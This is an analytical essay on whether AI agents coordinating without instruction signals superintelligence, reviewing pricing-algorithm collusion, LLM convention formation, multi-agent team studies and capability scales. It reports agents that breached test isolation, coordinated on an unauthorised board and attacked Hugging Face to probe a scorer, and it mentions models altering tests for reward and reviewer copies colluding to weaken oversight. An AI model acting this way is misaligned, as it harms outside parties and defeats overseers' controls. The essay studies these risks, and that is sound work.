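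The labels describe the AI's role, whereas Feng and colleagues' labels describe the user's. An AI "consultant" therefore has fairly little autonomy, while an agent whose user is the consultant has quite a lot.

A more capable system can act more autonomously, but it need not. However, OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI ("highly autonomous systems"), so an equally capable machine that waited for orders might not qualify.

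If the predictions in the last column are right, full autonomy would be fairly good evidence of very high capability. But Feng and colleagues point out that an agent of modest ability can also work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Morris and colleagues set a higher standard for level 5, because they assume that the AI acts as people would want without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. An agent that runs for a week has not necessarily met that standard, since people may simply have let it continue.

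### What makes something an agent?

Another approach is to ask whether a system acts to bring something about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The paper's counterexample is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if someone widened the pipe.

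Their main example is a mouse standing on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up on the square it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, the two chances swap, and a mouse that learns this from repeated attempts will start choosing left. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done just as well before the change, but it would keep turning right afterwards.

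A thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat many trained systems the same way. A policy learned through reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a system's behaviour, usually stays fixed after training, so they count the training process as an agent but not the policy alone.

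A language model's learned numbers also normally stay fixed during use, but new text in its context can change what it does. If a calculator tool began returning wrong answers, an agent might detect the errors and do the sums in code instead. In that respect it would satisfy the definition, unlike the thermostat.

The definition is less useful for deciding whether several copies of a model are one agent or many. If a human and a robot have exactly the same objective, Kenton and colleagues' method wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. Copies of a model with a shared objective could cause the same error. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. Being an agent doesn't take much intelligence either, since the mouse counts as one.

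### Three practical checks

In the earlier example, an agent starts six subagents to write a report. To find out how far it acted without instruction, an investigator could first look for what led it to do so. The user's prompt might mention delegation, or the developer's standing instructions might recommend it for long tasks. The surrounding program might start subagents automatically for requests over a certain length. If none of these explains it, training may have rewarded delegation, though outsiders can rarely inspect the training. Feng and colleagues consider reading the code a low-effort first step, but it doesn't capture how the agent and user interact.

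The investigator could next change the environment by making subagents slow and expensive, or by setting a task that doesn't divide well. If the agent still starts six subagents, it may be following a fixed rule or a habit, but if it does the work alone, it is responding to what subagents achieve. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines its lowest level as fixed automation that fails after even minor changes.

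The kind of change matters, because ordinary automation adapts to any change its designers planned for. The data centre's software, for example, responds well to a higher load. A better test would be to make extra servers slow the whole system down, perhaps because they all compete for one database. Software with a fixed rule would keep adding servers and slow the system further, much like the thermostat with the cooling device.

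Finally, the investigator can remove the suspected cause. Suppose the standing instructions contain a sentence recommending delegation, and the agent starts subagents in 90 of 100 runs. If removing the sentence reduces this to 5 of 100, the sentence explains most of the behaviour. If the number falls only to 88, something else is enough to produce the behaviour. The sentence could also be enough on its own, because a trained habit can hide its effect. Testing for such a habit requires training a similar model without the reward suspected of causing it, which is usually practical only for the developer.

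The same check can distinguish an intermediate goal from one of the agent's own aims. In the login example, the user could paste the full article into the prompt. If the agent still tries to open an account, reading the article was not its only reason for doing so.

### Does training count as instruction?

Someone might object that training instructs a system in everything it does. Developers choose the data and the rewards, and training uses these to set the model's parameters, which produce its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues give this objection some support, because they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

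A person can cause a behaviour without specifying it. Developers often reward results, such as code that passes a set of tests. A model could earn that reward by writing good code or by altering the tests, even if no developer asked it to alter them. If every cause counted as an instruction, people's genes and upbringing would count as instructions for everything they do, and the word "instruction" would no longer distinguish a nightly backup from an agent with its own aim.

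Training comes closest to instruction when developers deliberately reward the behaviour itself. Scoring a model higher for handing work to subagents, for example, is much like giving it a standing instruction to delegate. If developers reward only correct answers, and delegation helps produce them, nobody has specified delegation, but it is unsurprising when it appears. It would be more surprising if copies of a model trained only on solitary tasks began leaving each other notes.

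"Uninstructed" is still a meaningful term despite this objection, but how strongly an uninstructed behaviour suggests superintelligence depends on whether training rewarded it. If training rewards a behaviour directly, ordinary models will probably learn it too, so its likelihood ratio as a sign of superintelligence will be close to 1. If nothing in training rewarded it, the ratio could be higher, but only if ordinary models rarely produce the same behaviour by accident.

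## Has coordination that nobody asked for been observed in AI systems?

Researchers have observed coordination that nobody asked for several times, starting with programs far simpler than a language model. In most of these cases, someone gave each program or agent a task, and they then coordinated in ways nobody had specified. The simplest program only fills in a table of numbers. The most capable are the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026.

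### Pricing algorithms

Economists call it tacit collusion when competing firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn this by trial and error. They simulated a market with two firms selling similar products, and a separate algorithm set each firm's price. Nobody told the algorithms to collude. They couldn't send each other messages, and they knew nothing about the market beforehand.

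The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table with a number for every price it could charge in every situation. There were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the profit the firm will eventually make if it charges that price in that situation. After each period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

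new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the weight given to new experience, and δ is the weight given to profit one period later. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the next situation is 6. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. The algorithm picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

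Each experiment had 1,000 sessions. A session normally ended when neither algorithm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues then calculated how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the level of a monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

For example, if a firm would earn 20 under competition and 30 under monopoly, a profit of 28.5 is a gain of 85%. Across the settings they tried, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the version they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

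The high prices depended on the algorithms' ability to respond to each other. When Calvano and colleagues removed the memory of past prices, the gain nearly disappeared. It also fell to 16% when they made the algorithms short-sighted by reducing δ to 0.35. Rounding prices to the 15 allowed values could by itself produce a gain of about 12%.

They also forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period after the session had settled. The other algorithm cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level. For instance, if both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, however large the forced cut was. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut its price first lost money overall. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, which distinguishes collusion from prices that are merely high.

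Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this explanation. They reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced price cut, then tested the trained algorithms with learning switched off. They found that the return to high prices does not by itself show that the algorithms are punishing the cut. In their view, the threat of punishment deters only price cuts that no profit-maximising firm would choose, and prices stay high because the algorithms never try the profitable ones.

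Some of the original results fit this criticism. In 92% of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from every starting point, not only after cheating. But after a small forced cut, both algorithms went even lower before recovering, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back. Both sides agree that the prices are high, but if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, the algorithms are less like a cartel than like two programs stuck in the same pattern.

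High prices can also arise with even less interaction. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing methods can produce them without learned threats. It also describes a 2021 analysis in which two firms ran identical copies of an algorithm that ignored the rival's prices. With no random noise in the market, the copies reached the same internal state after two rounds and moved together from the third, which an observer might have mistaken for an agreement.

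Some evidence also comes from real markets. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues looked at German petrol stations with one local rival. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. We would expect this if the programs were affecting each other. But firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the study can't show whether the programs learned to keep prices high or followed rules someone had written.

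*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used deep reinforcement learning, a more capable method that replaces the table used in simpler methods with a neural network. Its agents converged on cooperation in some runs, and the paper concludes that competing on price is "a relatively simple control task".

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that language models could skip the long training that Q-learning needs. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that their training data includes textbook accounts of how firms behave in markets with few competitors. A language model that keeps prices high might therefore have worked out the strategy itself or learned it from its training data. The same uncertainty applies to other experiments with groups of language models.

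### Shared conventions

People often settle on a convention, such as a greeting or a word for something, without anyone choosing it for the whole group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models would do the same.

The experiment used groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the choices and results of its last five interactions, but the prompt didn't mention a wider group. The agents therefore had a reason to match their current partner, but they weren't told to make the whole group agree or rewarded for doing so.

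All four models tested nevertheless reached agreement across the whole group. Three, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within about 15 rounds of play across the population, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Different runs settled on different letters, so the agents were not all just picking a built-in favourite.

Groups still settled on some letters more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference at the start. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically even. By their third interaction the share had risen to 56.3%, a bias that testing one agent at the start would have missed. It arose because the model responded differently to equivalent histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time.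 With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

The researchers also overturned conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had already adopted.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the rules of this game make agreement trivial, because agents favour the last word that matched. They also suspected that the models had recognised the game from their training data and were reproducing the result described there.

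In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that when they asked the models whether they thought they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, every response described a two-player game. The models also said that the best move after a success was to repeat it, but if every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, the group would have remained divided. The models gave in to a stubborn minority too, which a model following a memorised script should not have done.

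This is good evidence against a memorised script, since the training data could not have specified which letter 24 agents should adopt in a particular run. It is weaker evidence against the claim that agreement is easy. In the two-letter version, agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time, and these two habits may explain most of the agreement. The researchers' theoretical model, in which agents follow a few fixed rules, reached agreement in much the same way as the language models.

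Later studies support this deflationary reading. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulated groups that were impractically large to run with live models. It replaced each model with a record of how that model tends to respond to each recent history, which closely reproduced the live models' behaviour. The agents in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) received no rewards, yet in one example 24 copies of GPT-4o still settled on a shared label. The paper examines whether such agreement reflects reasoning, bias or chance, since a label that gets slightly ahead by luck can spread as agents copy what they have seen.

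*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) compared seven families of models and found that when different models play together, the stronger model's convention takes over. Its explanation is that language models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents agreed only in groups below a certain size, and that size depended on the model.

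### Measuring joint information

Agreement is one kind of coordination, and identical copies can achieve it by doing the same thing. Coordination in which team members take different roles is more interesting but harder to recognise from the outside. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for it by measuring the information that the members' actions provide together but not individually.

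Suppose two people each write down a random bit, 0 or 1, and we want to know whether the bits match.

| First bit | Second bit | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |

If we see only that the first bit is 0, the chance that the two bits match is still 50%. The same is true if we see only the second bit, so we have to see both to know whether they match. In information theory, the pair carries one bit of information about the match, although each bit alone carries none. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy.

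Information can also be redundant, if several members carry the same information, or unique to one member. The measure divides the total between these types:

joint information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergy

In the matching example, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1. If both people had copied the same random bit and we wanted to know its value, either copy would be enough, so the result would be 1 = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0. This is why *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that members who act as perfect clones can't produce synergy.

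One of Riedl's tests applies the idea over time:

score = information the group's current result gives about its next result − the sum of the information each member's action gives about it

Suppose two members each show one bit, and whether the bits match now determines whether they will match in the next round. The group's result gives one bit of information about the future and each member alone gives none, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. If both members instead always show the same bit, and it never changes, the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. A positive score therefore suggests synergy, but synergy can still be present when the score is negative, because the formula subtracts shared information more than once.

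Riedl tried this with a number-guessing game. Ten agents, all running GPT-4.1, each proposed a whole number, and the total had to equal a hidden target. They couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know how many agents were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is difficult for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 63 and all ten guess 6, the total is 60, which is too low. If they all move up to 7, the total is 70, which is too high. They can succeed if seven stay at 6 and three move to 7, but they have no way to discuss who should move.

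Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona, with details such as an age, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl compared the results with the same data shuffled in two ways. One mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted the agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke any alignment between them.

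The evidence of synergy was statistically strong across the whole experiment but weak for any single group. On the test above, only about 3.5% of groups differed from the shuffled data at the 5% significance level, fewer than the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce in a well-calibrated test. Combining the results from all the groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, since many small deviations in the same direction can add up. It would therefore be risky to claim that any particular group had begun to act as a whole.

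Coordination was most stable among agents told to consider the others. On average, what three agents did together helped predict the group's next error only in that condition. However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both tended to do better. This makes sense because the agents had to share a goal and still make different guesses.

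The coordination in this experiment was uninstructed only in a limited sense. Nobody specified which agent should guess high and which low. But Riedl gave the agents a joint target, so the goal was to coordinate, and the condition with the most direct instruction about other agents produced the clearest teamwork.

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, although Qwen3's agents sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others might do. The version of Llama with 8 billion parameters mostly kept overshooting in both directions. So the game was too hard for the smallest model, but other models from 2024 and 2025 could manage it.

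Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thinking, because it also appears in simple learning programs and in models of how things spread through a population. Riedl and Rosas describe research that also found synergy inside several ordinary language models, between components in the middle layers, but not in untrained networks with random settings.

The measure also has practical limits. Researchers disagree about how to define redundancy, and the full calculation grows so quickly that it is impractical with six or more parts. Riedl therefore relied mainly on pairs and groups of three, which could miss coordination among larger groups.

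### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

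METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents were trying to get a passing score on assigned tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. Their goal therefore came from the test, although nobody had specified the method and the agents identified the attack as outside the scope of their tasks. They coordinated without being instructed to, but this doesn't show that they had developed an aim of their own.

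According to METR, the agents collaborated to reach milestones that they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In the pricing and naming experiments, by contrast, each agent was rewarded only for its own results, and none had to give anything up for the group.

METR's account has limitations. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The rough counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the conclusion about motive, which depends on interpreting the written reasoning of the agents under investigation.

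Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at the University of Cambridge, thinks the incident shows poor configuration. In the Live Science article *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he said there was no evidence of anything related to artificial superintelligence. He dismissed the agents' work as "script kiddie automation", the kind of attack a novice carries out with ready-made tools. He was responding to claims that AI had reached a point of runaway progress, not to METR's findings about how the agents worked together.

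Poor configuration can explain why the agents could cooperate, but not why hundreds of them did or how they achieved more together than separately. Crowcroft's conclusion about superintelligence doesn't depend on the configuration, though, because agents can work together in surprising ways without being superintelligent. CBS News similarly reports, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that agents already work autonomously and collaboratively although nobody has achieved superintelligence.

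### How much intelligence does coordination require?

The simplest forms of unrequested coordination require very little. Two tables of 3,375 numbers were enough to keep prices high, and a record of a language model's habits was enough to produce a shared convention. Even if the pricing algorithms did learn to punish each other, they did so without understanding markets or what a competitor is.

More capable systems coordinate faster and in less restricted settings. At typical settings, the pricing algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle in a market that never changed. Language models agreed on a letter within a few rounds, without training on that game. In each experiment, though, researchers provided the information that connected the agents, whether it was the rival's last price, a partner's letter or a report that the total was too high.

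The Hugging Face agents had no such arrangement, and they divided up work whose steps nobody had listed in advance. That probably takes considerably more ability than matching letters, but we can't tell from the incident how much more, because it wasn't an experiment that compared the agents with weaker models. To find the minimum ability needed, researchers would have to give progressively weaker models the same kind of task and the same opportunity to communicate, and see which still worked together.

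## Would uninstructed coordination mark a threshold of superintelligence?

Uninstructed coordination can't mark a threshold of superintelligence by itself, because systems as simple as a pair of pricing algorithms already show it. Anyone who still thinks it is a sign needs an argument about what the coordination achieves and why it happens. A plausible one has three premises:

1. Coordination multiplies ability, so subsystems that work together can do far more than any of them could alone.
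2. If they work together without instruction, the system is setting its own aims.
3. Only a superintelligence could multiply its ability in this way and also set its own aims.

The three premises together imply that any AI system whose subsystems coordinate without instruction is superintelligent, but each premise is doubtful.

### Related claims

The argument doesn't seem to have a standard published version, but several people have made similar claims. One is that a network of AI agents can be generally intelligent even if no agent in it is, much as a company can build an airliner that none of its employees could design alone. If so, people who test one model at a time could overlook an AGI. They would have to test the whole network, perhaps by checking whether it keeps its goals over long periods, reassigns roles when conditions change, finds new tools, corrects its own mistakes and solves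 problems outside its original field. In the preprint *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Przemyslaw Chojecki also expects AGI to come more easily from many coordinated agents than from a single model.

Coordination would help a network pass such a test, but the test mostly concerns what the network can do. The comparison with companies is also limited, because employees are generally intelligent before they join. It doesn't show that a network of less general agents would become generally intelligent.

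The highest level of OpenAI's scale of progress towards AGI, which it shared with staff in July 2024, comes close to the argument. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists five levels: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organizations, which can do the work of an organization. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI believed it was then at the chatbot level. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale.

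An AI that could do the work of any organization would outperform every individual at many things, so it might well be superintelligent by definitions that compare a machine with one person at a time. But the level describes the work an AI can do, regardless of how it does it. A single model could reach it without coordinating anything, and a thousand copies might fail to reach it if they were badly organized. "Organization" is also vague, since it could mean a village bakery or a car manufacturer.

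A US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, contains a legal definition of artificial superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It is not law. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced.

The bill's definition has three parts, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does. The system can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It could also potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control. The performance standard is much lower than Bostrom's, since "match or exceed" across "most" domains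 is closer to AGI. But coordination is not one of the three parts, so a group of agents could coordinate without instruction and still not meet the definition.

### Does coordination multiply ability?

Coordination improves AI agents' performance on some tasks but makes it much worse on others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

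Each team had one of four structures. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. A centralised team had an orchestrator, while the agents in a decentralised team debated among themselves. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, and its agents could also message each other directly.

Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same limit on total steps. With a limit of 40, for example, a single agent could take all 40 steps in a row, while four agents would have 10 each. This makes the comparison fairer than one in which the team also gets far more computing power, as Claude Research did when it beat a single agent.

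| Tasks | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.347 (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office work | 0.629 | 0.664 (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.350 (independent) | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | 0.511 (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 (hybrid) | −39.1% |

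These are the best results for each set of tasks. The worst result overall was a 70% fall, for independent teams in Minecraft, and the average change across all teams was −0.3%.

The records of individual runs help explain the difference. On a financial question, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to search the sources one at a time and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work mattered, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

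Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to perform worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less room to improve and coordination still adds overhead. The threshold is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already scored 0.629 at office work, while centralised teams did 19% worse than a single agent that scored only 0.344 on command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues' full statistical model explained just over a third of the variation in performance on new data, though it picked the best structure in 87% of cases.

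The teams had at most four agents, so these results might not apply to much larger groups. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) compared team sizes for building web applications and found that average token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the average and the total rose. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, however, so a larger team might still finish sooner or do better work.

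The runs with more than a thousand subagents show that very large teams can succeed when the work divides well and someone pays for the extra computing. The benefit of coordination therefore depends partly on the task and the budget, not only on the agents' intelligence, so a large gain from teamwork may just mean that the task was well suited to it.

### Scoring the gain

Chojecki's paper proposes a way to measure how much a system gains from coordination. His Autonomous AI Scale runs from level 0, fixed automation, through level 3, "baby AGI", and level 4, full AGI, to level 5, superintelligence. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, such as planning, memory and coordination. To score coordination, testers compare a single agent with the best team on the same tasks and with the same total resources:

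lift = (team quality − solo quality) ÷ (1 − solo quality)

The lift is the team's gain over the single agent, divided by the gap between the single agent's score and a perfect score of 1. It is zero if the team does no better than the single agent. If one agent scores 0.60 and the best team scores 0.80, the lift is 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50.

The scale then subtracts a penalty for deadlock and wasted effort:

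coordination score = lift × (1 − penalty)

The penalty is the share of runs that end in an unresolved conflict or go round in a loop, plus a quarter of the share with too many messages and a quarter of the share in which agents repeat themselves. If 8% of runs end in conflict and 8% have too many messages, the penalty is 8% + 2% = 10%, which lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. Without the final step, which calibrates the score against a baseline and a target, the system narrowly misses level 3, which requires 0.50. Level 4 requires 0.70 and level 5 requires 0.90.

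Applying the formula to the results from Kim and colleagues gives a lift of about 0.43 for financial analysis, 0.09 for office work, 0.04 for web research, 0.01 for command-line tasks and zero for the other two. The average is about 0.10, far below level 3 even before any penalty. This estimate is rough because Chojecki calculates the lift separately for each task, counting gains in full and losses as zero. The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On financial analysis, Kim and colleagues report that Google's models scored 0.280 with a single agent and 0.740 with an orchestrator, a lift of 0.64. An ordinary model from 2025 could therefore pass the coordination test for baby AGI on a few well-chosen tasks.

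If a single agent does every task perfectly, no team can improve on it, so the formula gives it a coordination score of zero. The scale combines scores by multiplication (in a weighted geometric mean), so the overall score is also zero, and a superintelligence that never needed help would fail the test. A slightly less than perfect system might pass, since an improvement from 0.98 alone to 0.998 with a team gives a lift of 0.90.

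Coordination alone is never enough for level 5, because the system must also beat groups of human experts in every family of tasks tested. Chojecki requires the lead to be statistically significant and suggests a cut-off of two standard errors. A small lead can meet that cut-off if there are enough tasks. For example, if a system leads the experts by an average of 0.01 over 400 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.10 from task to task, the standard error is 0.10 ÷ √400 = 0.005, so the lead equals two standard errors.

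The scale doesn't measure whether coordination was uninstructed, so a team that an engineer assembled gets the same score as one that formed by itself. The scale is also untested, since Chojecki made up the numbers in his worked results and released no tasks on which to evaluate a real system. The formula is still useful for separating the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of extra computing.

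### Does acting together show that a system has its own aims?

The Hugging Face agents worked together in ways nobody had specified, but many did so to pass a test that people had given them. The pricing algorithms likewise coordinated to earn the profit that programmers had told each of them to pursue.

Someone could reply that the group may have an aim even if its members don't. For example, the two pricing algorithms returned to high prices after a forced cut, as they would if the pair aimed to keep prices high.

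Groups often produce results that neither the group nor its members are aiming for. Drivers cause traffic jams, for example, and a jam may re-form soon after the police clear it. There is better reason to attribute an aim to a group if it finds new ways to achieve the same result when someone blocks the old one. If engineers deleted a message board and the agents using it started passing notes in file names, the group would be adapting. But it might be doing so only because its members still needed information for their tasks.

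Cancelling the tasks would be more informative. If the agents knew that they could no longer affect their results but kept recruiting other copies and building new channels, their assignments would no longer explain the behaviour. They might have an aim of their own, or training might have left them with a habit of setting up channels wherever they can. Researchers could distinguish the two by making new channels useless, for instance by blocking every message sent through them. An agent that keeps building them anyway is probably following a habit.

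### Could only a superintelligence do both?

People often set their own goals and achieve more by working together, without becoming a superintelligence. Five neighbours can decide to build a playground, divide the work and finish something none of them could have built alone. Wolves also hunt in packs without being told to, and can bring down animals that one wolf could not.

The argument seems to fail even if it is limited to machines, because several copies of an AGI could presumably organise themselves about as well as the neighbours did. Coordination towards a self-chosen goal would then be evidence of roughly human-level ability at most, and the example of the wolves suggests that it may require less.

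The argument is stronger if it includes a standard for the group's performance, such as requiring the copies to organise themselves and then outperform every human institution across a very wide range of work. Meeting this standard, which resembles the strict one for a collective superintelligence, would be excellent evidence of superintelligence. But nearly all of the evidence would come from the performance, because a single model that did the same work at a user's request would be just as superintelligent.

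A threshold would also need a fairly sharp change at some level of ability, and Kim and colleagues didn't find one. Their agents' performance rose roughly linearly with the models' scores on a general capability index. Researchers had set up the teams in this study, and no model was close to superintelligent, so a jump at higher levels remains possible. So far, though, nothing suggests that coordination suddenly appears or becomes much more effective once a system passes a particular level of ability.

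### The likelihood ratio

Uninstructed coordination could still be useful evidence of superintelligence without being proof. Its usefulness depends largely on how common the behaviour is among systems that aren't superintelligent. Even if every superintelligence showed it and only one in ten other systems did (a likelihood ratio of 10), seeing it would raise a prior probability of 1% to only about 9%.

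How common uninstructed coordination is depends on how it is defined. If any shared pattern that nobody requested counts, the ratio is close to 1, because ordinary language models produce such patterns almost whenever they have the chance, as the naming experiments showed. The ratio could be higher if the agents must find a channel that nobody gave them, divide up difficult work and rely on one another's results. This kind of coordination is rarer, but the Hugging Face agents seem to have achieved it without showing any of the wide-ranging superiority that defines superintelligence.

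Whether agents coordinate depends on their opportunities as well as their intelligence. Agents in a badly secured test can easily find one another, while more capable agents in a well-secured one may have no way to communicate. Comparing how often the two groups coordinate would mostly measure how well each test was secured. Researchers would need to give both groups the same opportunities to communicate, including some that are hard to find.

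Counting each participating agent as separate evidence would also overstate the evidence. A hundred copies of one model in the same environment have the same training and the same opportunity, so they are closer to a single observation. If they were 100 independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, their combined ratio would be almost 14,000.

A test for uninstructed coordination would miss a superintelligence that acts only when asked. Developers might have trained such a system to wait for instructions, since most customers want a system that stays within them.

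Training of this kind could make the sign misleading. Suppose developers guard their most powerful systems so carefully that only 2% of superintelligences ever coordinate without instruction, while 10% of less capable systems do. The likelihood ratio would be 0.2, and seeing the behaviour would lower a 1% probability of superintelligence to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but the ratio does depend on how people build and supervise AI systems, and it could fall below 1.

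### A warning about oversight

Uninstructed coordination is more convincing as a warning that people don't fully control what their systems are doing than as a threshold of superintelligence. If engineers isolate a thousand agents and later find that the agents have been exchanging messages, the isolation has failed, regardless of how intelligent the agents are.

The Senate bill makes much the same distinction. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" separately from superintelligence, as one in which an AI system, for example, acts against its instructions, operates beyond the scope people intended, pursues unintended goals or undermines oversight. Any one of these is enough, even if the system doesn't match human abilities. The bill would have the US Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for the likelihood of such incidents, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for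 refusing to take part.

The definition is so broad that, read literally, it would cover a chatbot that writes 600 words when its instructions allow 500. Uninstructed coordination can be equally harmless, as when agents settle on the same name for a file. It is a more serious warning if the agents have access to important systems, hide their messages or continue after someone tells them to stop.

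Coordination can also weaken a safeguard that depends on agents working separately. Suppose two copies of a model review every piece of code, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the faults get past both copies. But if one copy finds a way to read the other's verdict and always agrees with it, 10% get through, although the records still show two approvals. This can happen even if the copies aren't superintelligent and don't intend any harm.

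## Can test scores or scientific discoveries show superintelligence?

Test scores and scientific discoveries are more direct evidence of superintelligence than coordination, because they concern what a system can achieve. Both can still mislead, because a test covers only the tasks its designers chose, and companies often announce discoveries before outside experts have checked them.

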